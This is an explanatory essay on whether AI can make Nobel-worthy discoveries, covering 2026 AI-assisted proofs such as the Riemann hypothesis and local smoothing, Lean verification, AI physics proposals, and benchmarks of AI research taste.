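On 6 December 2026, at the start of Nobel Week, two of the year's medicine laureates described AI as an aid to scientists. Karl Deisseroth and Georg Nagel share the prize with Peter Hegemann for optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light. In Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), Nagel says people must interpret AI's answers and check whether they are true. Deisseroth says AI shows what methods of reasoning can achieve in principle, and that once people know a problem can be understood, they can work on understanding it themselves.

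Deisseroth's remark implicitly gives AI a larger role than a microscope's, since AI can show that a problem has a solution by solving it. But Deisseroth also insists that people work things out in their own words, and this argument for seeing AI as a tool would hold however much AI improved. If the aim of science is for people to understand the world, a machine's answer is incomplete until someone understands it. The argument is weaker for medicine, where a drug can work for decades before anyone knows why.

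*노벨상 수상자들이 본 AI 과학혁명…“결국 책임은 인간 몫”* (송, 2026) reports that three other laureates expect AI to be a powerful tool for hard problems but stress that people remain responsible for the results. That seems right for now, but responsibility for the work is a separate question from the ability to do it.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer an economic model of AI as a tool. In it, AI is a better way to search huge spaces of combinations, and human judgement remains part of the process. The benefits vary by field and by task. Biology has plenty of data to search, while physics has few anomalies to learn from. AlphaFold is a strong aid to design, but the tools for generating questions are subtler.

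Bisht and colleagues make the most systematic case that present agents are useful co-scientists but "not built for" autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They think the obstacles lie in how developers train and use the agents, so larger models and better supporting software won't be enough. People still choose the problems, and published papers leave out much of what laboratory scientists know. Training on human preferences pulls models towards the consensus, and most tests reward a single correct prediction instead of a long investigation. Bisht and colleagues make an exception for mathematics because software can check proofs quickly.

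They also argue against treating AlphaFold as a step towards autonomy. AlphaFold succeeded on a problem that people had stated fifty years earlier, with a clear criterion for success. Extrapolating from this to an autonomous scientist requires assuming either that the human judgement was unnecessary or that the same methods could reproduce it.

This argument is convincing about AlphaFold but less so about future models. Bisht and colleagues cite Ríos-García and colleagues' evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for only 1.5 percent. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better software can't fix poor reasoning. But judging by the same figures, a better model might, and models have improved since their paper appeared in May. In the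 Livermore heating test, for instance, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped with a faulty simulator that older models could not handle. Choosing a good problem may still be a different kind of ability that won't improve in the same way.

### The case for taking people out

King starts from the size of some scientific problems. Even a yeast cell has thousands of interacting genes, proteins and other molecules, and nobody can keep track of all the interactions. Building a model that can predict how the cell responds to interference would take an enormous number of coordinated experiments. King imagines thousands of AI scientists, each working on one part of the cell, with others designing experiments on how the parts interact. On this view, giving a biologist a better tool would be a poor substitute, because the biologist still couldn't follow the whole system.

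King also thinks machines could be less attached to bad ideas. They have no reputation to lose and no career invested in a theory, so they can keep exploring hypotheses that a person would have dropped. He admits that models trained on human papers absorb human prejudices, and he would design systems to reason differently from one another.

King draws an analogy with chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a program play as a team, often called a centaur. The person supplied strategic judgement and the program did the calculation. As programs improve, though, the person's contribution can become useless or even harmful. King expects the same pattern in science, at different times in different fields, but he writes that for the foreseeable future the most capable systems will combine people and machines.

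The economist Noah Smith puts more weight on the number of researchers. *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the average ability of American researchers has fallen by between 37 and 53 percent as the profession has expanded. The most able people tend to enter research first, so hiring ten times as many researchers would lower the average further. Like Clark, Smith expects copies of AI models to avoid this decline, since each copy is as able as the original.

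Smith's version of the argument doesn't require agents to collaborate well, because they could work on different questions in parallel. This partly answers the worry that a thousand copies of one model would all try the same idea. Someone or something would still have to choose a thousand questions worth asking, and ideally the copies would also approach them differently. When Bisht and colleagues asked models to propose new hypotheses, ten different models produced only slightly more varied hypotheses than one model did.

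The argument depends on agents being able to work as autonomous researchers. Smith's examples don't show that they can, but they are fairly good evidence for the view that AI is a tool. He cites six drug-development collaborations between Anthropic and other organisations. The results include an 89 percent cut in the time needed to review manufacturing records and about 35,000 antibody designs. Most of the work is still preclinical, and Smith himself calls such efforts minor and preliminary.

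### Does removing the person speed up discovery?

The chess analogy has some experimental support. In a meta-analysis that King discusses, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 studies and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. Teams did worse at making decisions than at creating things. Many of the tasks were short, such as diagnosing medical cases or spotting deepfakes, so the result is weak evidence about research that takes years.

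The evidence so far favours keeping people involved in research. Bisht and colleagues cite a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which quality declined under full automation. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites a test of eight open-source research systems, none of which got from reading the literature to validated results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) concludes that collaboration under human control is still the most reliable way to use these systems.

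Keeping people involved need not take much time. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system with seven settings, from full automation to human approval of every stage. One setting involves people at only six important points, such as forming the hypothesis and designing the experiment. If a computational project has 50 steps and the agent takes six minutes on each, the project takes 5 hours without review. If a person needs half an hour to review a step, reviewing every step raises the total to 30 hours, but reviewing only six raises it to 8. Those three extra hours add little to a project that also includes a four-day yeast experiment.

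A thousand projects would need 3,000 hours of human review, about a year and a half of one person's working time. So the case for removing people is strongest at the scale Smith and King imagine, provided there are enough laboratories to do the experiments. For a single great discovery in biology or chemistry, removing the last few human decisions might barely change when it happens.

### Whose discovery would it be?

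King would give an AI system substantial credit for a discovery if it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Galileo's telescope meets only the last condition. Adam arguably meets all four for its findings about yeast genes. AlphaFold doesn't meet them for the method that won the prize, but it has a better claim to credit for an individual structure, because the predicted shape is a testable statement about nature that no person had made.

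Whether journals should list an AI as an author is a separate question, and so is who bears responsibility. King leaves responsibility with people and institutions even when a machine had the idea. To establish that a machine had the idea, investigators would need the kind of record that King also wants for assigning autonomy levels.

King's test for credit doesn't fit well with his definition of a tool. He writes that any break in the research cycle "returns the system to the status of a tool". An AI might read existing data on Parkinson's disease, propose an unexpected cause, design the experiment that could confirm it and correctly interpret the outcome, while people carry out the experiment by hand. That human step breaks the cycle, so the AI would be a tool by King's definition, yet it would also pass his test for substantial credit.

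### Which forecasts need an autonomous scientist?

Clark's forecast is compatible with the view that AI is a tool. It requires only a discovery by a team of people and an AI, so it could come true in April 2027 even if Bisht and colleagues are right about everything. AlphaFold would arguably have fulfilled a 2019 prediction that people and AI would together produce Nobel-winning work within two years, although the team built that AI rather than working with it as a team member. Altman's forecast of novel insights is also compatible with the tool view, but Rodriques's isn't, because he expects an AI to make the discovery alone.

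The imaginary Parkinson's discovery would be hard to classify under the Nobel Turing Challenge. King requires the machine to supply the decisive idea, which it would have done. But he also requires high autonomy, and with people running the experiment, the machine would be at about level 2 on his scale. Newspapers would probably still call the result a discovery by AI, and supporters of both views could claim it as a success.

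## Why did the first major AI discoveries come in mathematics and theory?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that a kind of square grid came close to the maximum. According to OpenAI, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with many more such pairs, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* calls this arguably the first time an AI system had resolved a major open conjecture. By early December AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and had settled several other famous problems, but it had produced no result of similar importance in chemistry or medicine. Much of the difference comes from how people check proofs.

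### A fast and certain verdict

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language in which both a theorem and its proof are written as code. Lean users can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

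Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, gives a tiny example:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The part between the colons is the statement. The proof goes after "by", where "sorry" marks it as missing. Replacing "sorry" with "rfl", which proves an equation whose two sides are the same by definition, completes the proof. A mathematician or an AI can plan a long proof as a chain of smaller statements that all end in "sorry", then fill the gaps one at a time. If an attempt fails, Lean shows where, and the AI tries again.

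Automatic proof checking matters most for long arguments. A model that gets 99.9 percent of its steps right has a 0.999^10,000 chance, or about 1 in 22,000, of writing a correct 10,000-step proof in one attempt. With a checker, it can find the ten or so wrong steps and redo them. Developers can also use the checker in training, rewarding a model whenever its proof passes, without paying an expert to grade each attempt.

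Until recently, translating a proof into this form took too much work for everyday research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had produced in 11 days.

Lean is only part of the explanation, because AI systems find many proofs without it. On 6 October OpenAI published results from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of them, of which OpenAI considered 63 percent fully solved. Only 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. The model had written the others only in ordinary mathematical prose, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some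 "could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

Even without Lean, a mathematician or another model can check a proof by reading it, without growing cells or building a detector. Failed attempts are also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost about as much as the successes, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or around $1,000 to $11,000 for each published result. At that price, a method that fails nine times in ten is still usable, as long as people can tell which attempts failed.

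### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that seems right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

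People would notice that slip quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would qualify, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In OpenAI's October release, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra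 from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

The same gap appears in newer results. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, under which any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the ordinary sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many such spheres, which needs a separate check.

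### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error in this estimate to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½ (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It implies the best possible bound on the error.

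For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that for x equal to a trillion or more, the error is less than √x · ln(x)/(8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, chose the problem. He had planned since his student days to attempt it one day, and he also supplied the starting point. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov had found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. To limit the number of solutions N of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero m times over at each one. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

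N · m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

The more often the zeros repeat, the tighter the limit. Derivatives provide the repeated zeros for polynomials, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a part of number theory where something like Stepanov's trick might be possible. Claude, Anthropic's model, then proposed getting the repetition from a long chain of operations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge says that Claude was far ahead of him near the end, and that he is not an expert in some of the mathematics the proof uses.

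The work took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Establishing what the statement meant was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

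The other worry was a bug in Lean itself. Developers had found one earlier that year that could have let it accept a false proof, so volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a rewrite of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the rewrite passed every check a day later. An explanation for human readers is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide, which three AI systems helped to write, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

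By Bisht and colleagues' definition, Claude was a co-scientist because a person specified the problem. But it clearly supplied some of the decisive ideas, which AlphaFold did not do for the method that won its makers a Nobel Prize.

### Local smoothing

People contributed less to the autumn's other major proof, that of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge stated in 1991. A thin circular ripple travelling inwards becomes very strong when it reaches the centre, but only for about as long as it takes to travel its own width. If that width is a thousandth of the distance it travels, a snapshot at a random moment has about a one in a thousand chance of catching the peak. The conjecture says, roughly, that no arrangement of waves can stay strongly focused for a much larger share of the time, so the focusing at a typical moment is far weaker than in the worst case.

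The conjecture implies several others, including the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, because the segments can overlap a great deal, and the conjecture limits how efficient the overlap can be. Mathematicians measure this by thickening each segment into a tube of width δ. In n dimensions the volume of all the tubes together then behaves like

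V ≈ δⁿ⁻ᵈ

where d is the dimension of the set. In ordinary space (n = 3), a set with d = 2.5 would lose about 29 percent of its volume each time the width was halved. The conjecture says that d is always 3, so that halving the width removes only a sliver, as Quanta Magazine (2025) puts it. The connection with waves is that a wave can travel along a tube. If many tubes could share a tiny space, waves travelling along them could stay concentrated for longer than local smoothing allows.

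Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. OpenAI's models then proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The company had the proof on 18 October and a version verified in Lean the next day.

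杨 presents this as independent discovery by AI, which seems fair for the proof itself. But people had posed the problem, shown why it mattered and solved special cases that the models could learn from. They also have to make sense of the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

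### The rest of the autumn

The two proofs were part of a wave of results. These are some of the others:

| Date (2026) | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes: under a suitable external force, the equations for fluid flow can break down even if the flow starts out smooth |
| 26 October | OpenAI | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false: computers can solve a basic type of logic problem faster than most experts had thought possible |
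| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | VP and VNP differ: some polynomials that are easy to define have no efficient method of calculation |
| 24 November | OpenAI | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false: in some high-dimensional shapes, every path along the edges between certain corners is very long |
| 2 December | Google DeepMind, with the mathematician Carlo Pagano guiding its agents | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics of objects in number theory called class groups |

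Lean checks also played a part in most of these results, but again they don't settle everything. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's paper on VP and VNP, which Claude wrote, says the match between the formal and informal statements "was judged only by AI readers". None of the results would be eligible for a Nobel as mathematics, so AI's work in physics matters more for the forecasts.

### Physics without a checker

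OpenAI's October announcement also included a physics result, a proposed proof that the theory of the strong nuclear force exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The mathematics and computer science results came with Lean proofs. 杨 reports that experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, were still reviewing the physics result.

A more ambitious proposal came a month later. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and physicists have tried for about a century to combine it with quantum theory. The usual approach starts from a fixed spacetime and adds quantum ripples, or gravitons, as a series of small corrections. Some of these corrections come out infinite, and the method that removes infinities for other forces doesn't work for gravity.

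Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, avoids choosing a fixed spacetime. The proposal starts with a region whose boundary consists of the paths of light rays. On such a boundary, the equations that restrict the gravitational field become simple enough to solve. Chandrasekaran solves them first, turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones, and joins neighbouring regions by summing over every possible state of the boundary they share. In one such sum, for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the full answer is finite although the usual expansion gives an infinite one. A much simpler integral shows how this can happen:

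∫₁^∞ dx / (x(1 + gx)) = ln(1 + 1/g)

The answer is finite for any positive g, but expanding in powers of g before integrating gives an infinite first term, ∫₁^∞ dx/x.

Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model helped with several of the calculations and proofs over some months, using about 400 million tokens (short pieces of text). In the paper's tests, the theory recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a correction to that formula that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by other means, and an approximate form of Einstein's equations. A good theory must pass these tests, but only Einstein's equations have experimental support, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

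The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim doesn't think the paper passes even the theoretical tests. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, accepts that solving the equations on the light-ray boundaries looks sound, but gives several reasons why the quantum theory isn't established:

- There is more than one way to solve the restrictions before moving to quantum theory, and different ways will almost certainly lead to different theories.
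- The theory should give the same physics whatever coordinates are used to describe spacetime. The paper imposes this as an axiom and doesn't show that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- The argument that a region has a finite number of independent quantum states assumes that a certain quantity is finite, which is close to assuming the conclusion.
- The recovery of Einstein's equations relies on a mathematical operator that the paper never constructs.

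Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, avoids seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. This tally deserves little weight because Oppenheim did not check all of it and works on a competing theory of gravity. The specific objections are more serious, and other physicists can examine them. But in mathematics the equivalent argument about the Riemann proof ended in a day, and Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean.

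A second project with GPT-6 Astra had a more limited goal. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists mostly calculate with it by treating the interactions between particles as small corrections. This method fails for quantities such as the proton's mass, which comes mainly from the motion and interactions of the particles inside it. For the strong force, physicists can instead replace spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice, and calculate the full effect of the interactions at once. For more than fifty years, they have had no way to do this for the full Standard Model.

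The trouble is that the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. In the simplest case, a particle with momentum p has energy proportional to p. On a grid with spacing a, this becomes

E = sin(pa)/a

The two formulas agree near p = 0. But the sine is also zero at p = π/a, so a second particle appears there. The curve slopes the other way there, which gives this unwanted particle the opposite handedness. An existing method can remove it but doesn't determine the phase of a complex number in the equations, and for over 25 years nobody knew how to set that phase for the full model.

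Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, describes a candidate way to define the Standard Model on a lattice in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports that Craig already had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every required case. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra y la definición candidata del modelo estándar* (2026) reports that three specialists in lattice theory have reviewed the preprint.

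Part of the proof is written in Lean, which helps check the mathematics. Lean cannot show that the construction gives the physics of the Standard Model as the grid becomes infinitely fine, which VentureBeat lists as an open question. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Here too, a person chose the problem and came up with the main idea for solving it, and the AI did most of the hard technical work.

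### Why a theory waits for experiment

A theory can be mathematically sound and still be wrong about nature, which is why the theorists behind the Higgs boson waited from 1964 until 2013 for their prize. Higgs, and separately Englert and Robert Brout, had shown how particles that carry a force could acquire mass, but not that nature works this way. Physicists found the heavy particles that carry the weak force in 1983, which supported the theory, but rival theories could explain those masses without a Higgs boson.

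The theory also didn't predict how heavy the Higgs boson would be, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies, using several generations of particle accelerators. Two teams at CERN eventually found a particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton. If no such particle existed, each team would have had less than a one in three million chance of seeing a signal that strong. Brout had died in 2011, so he could not share the prize.

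Roger Penrose's half of the 2020 physics prize is the closest thing to a Nobel for a theorem. In 1965 Penrose proved that, if general relativity is right, black holes form under a wide range of conditions. He received the prize 55 years later, when astronomers had strong evidence that black holes exist, and two of those astronomers shared the other half.

A theory of quantum gravity will probably take longer to confirm than the Higgs boson did. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of CERN's largest accelerator, so physicists would have to find an indirect test. Craig's result is hard to test for a different reason, which is that experiments already support the Standard Model extremely well and a better definition of it doesn't by itself predict anything new to look for.

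### From proofs to the natural sciences

AI's progress from its first major conjecture in May to the Riemann hypothesis in November partly supports the inference that chemistry and medicine are a year or two behind. The models that write proofs are general, and their ability to carry out long technical arguments is useful in any science with theory or data to work on. GPT-6 Astra's results in physics show this, even if the gravity paper turns out to be wrong.

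Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a biology project in which thousands of AI agents analysed experimental data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupted genes with published research and suggested possible biological mechanisms. Scientists now have to test those mechanisms, which will take much longer than the analysis.

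The certainty of the verdict does not carry over. A correct proof settles the matter, whereas an experiment only changes the odds. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and a test gives the right answer nine times in ten whether the hypothesis is true or false. Each positive result multiplies the odds by nine, so it takes six in a row to get above 99 percent:

(1/999) × 9⁶ ≈ 532, or odds of 532 to 1

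Six four-day experiments like those of the yeast robot Adam, run one after another, would take 24 days for one hypothesis. A laboratory could run all six at the same time, but then it couldn't use the result of one to design the next. The calculation also assumes that the tests fail independently. Adam's mistake about the gene YIL033C shows how they can fail together, because repeating the same growth tests would only have confirmed the mistake.

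Mathematics also has an unusually large supply of ready-made questions. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 open problems because mathematicians had already stated them precisely enough for an answer to be right or wrong. The question "What causes Alzheimer's disease?" is not that precise, since it isn't clear in advance what form the answer would take or whether the measurements needed to find it exist yet.

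The natural sciences vary a lot in both respects. Protein structure prediction resembled mathematics in both, and AI solved it early. AI may well soon solve other problems that have a good simulator or a quick, cheap test. But Rodriques expects the first Nobel-worthy discovery by an AI to come from materials science or the treatment of brain diseases, where tests are slow and often ambiguous. The proofs of 2026 are therefore much weaker evidence for a 2030 date in those fields than in theoretical physics.

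## Can AI choose the questions worth asking?

An AI working alone in chemistry or medicine would rarely have a ready-made list of problems like the one OpenAI used in mathematics, so it would often need the research taste to find problems itself.

Taste covers at least three abilities: choosing a problem, judging an idea before testing it, and picking the next experiment. A chemist who wants better batteries might decide to work on the solid material that carries ions between the electrodes, guess that a neglected family of compounds would do this better than the usual ones, and then pick which compound to make first. The forecasts differ in how much of this the AI has to do:

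| Forecast | Choosing the problem | Judging ideas | Picking experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark: Nobel-winning discovery by April 2027 | People or AI | People or AI | People or AI |
| OpenAI: AI researcher by March 2028 | People can do it | Mostly AI | AI |
| Clark: AI designs its successor by December 2028 | The forecast supplies it: build a better AI | AI | AI |
| Rodriques: Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 | AI | AI | AI |
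| Nobel Turing Challenge, by 2050 | AI, for Kitano's second goal | AI | AI |

The best evidence is about picking experiments and the worst is about choosing problems, which is awkward for Rodriques's forecast because it needs both.

### Picking the next experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability on eight AI research tasks. They keep the tasks secret but published a similar one as an example. In it, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens of web text from a pool of about 5 billion to train a small language model to predict well-written text in nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool contains about 120 times as much Chinese as Zulu. The researcher has to judge how much junk to filter out and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu pages.

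To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn let the tested model only describe experiments and interpret the reports. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. The main measure is

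compute multiplier = (expert's GPU hours to reach a score) / (model's GPU hours to reach the same score)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37), which is like matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

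AI can already pick experiments very well when feedback is quick and clear. The quality of the final result has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method. This is closer to ordinary research, where a biologist looking for the cause of a disease, for example, has no score to consult. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had known the scoring method, which puts the model at a disadvantage in the comparison.

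To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 final AI submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. None contained an invention, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks probably reward invention too little to show whether a model is capable of it.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Evidence from the sciences is similar, though it comes from earlier models. In the 25,000 runs that Bisht and colleagues cite, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of runs and revised a belief after a contrary result in only 26 percent of cases.

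Good taste in experiments depends partly on predicting their results, since there is little point in running one whose outcome is obvious. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) applies this to agents that have more candidate experiments than they can run. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random noise allows.

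Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TastyBench* that better taste works like extra computing power, because a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an existing forecast of AI progress, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the abilities they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

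### Judging an idea before testing it

Researchers have studied this for longer, with less encouraging results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write research ideas or review them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

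The same team then checked what happened when people carried the ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea each, 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from experts. The researchers spent 103 hours on average doing the experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. These are the average scores out of 10:

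| | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, so it is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. Its more durable result is that human experts weren't good at judging ideas in advance either, since in most cases an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

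In 2026 several groups tried training models to better predict which research ideas will succeed. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of AI methods whose results on the same benchmark were already known. After training on such pairs, a small model picked the better method 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without this training.

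*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations instead. Its models read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and predicted which one other scientists cited more. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when their order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The best trained model scored 83.1 percent on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. On the main test it scored 82.7 percent, only slightly above the 81.6 percent of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, so general progress in AI may bring much of this ability.

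A judge of this quality would be useful but far from decisive. Suppose it had to find the best of 1,024 ideas in a knockout tournament and was right in 83 percent of all comparisons. The best idea would have to win ten rounds:

0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

That is about 160 times better than picking at random, but the best idea would still lose the tournament five times out of six. The real odds would be worse, because Tong and colleagues used pairs with clearly different citation counts, and the matchups in the last rounds would be closer.

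Tong and colleagues also used their judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three other language models picked its ideas over those of the untrained version about 80 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, and doing so changed the result in Si and colleagues' study.

There may also be a limit to how well anyone can judge which questions are worth asking. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using only pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time.

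Another approach is to compare AI ideas with what scientists did next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. Agents fairly often arrived at the same problem as a human paper but seldom at the same approach. Reviewers who didn't know the source gave the proposals and the papers nearly the same marks for presentation, but for expected success they gave the proposals 50 out of 100 and the papers 71.

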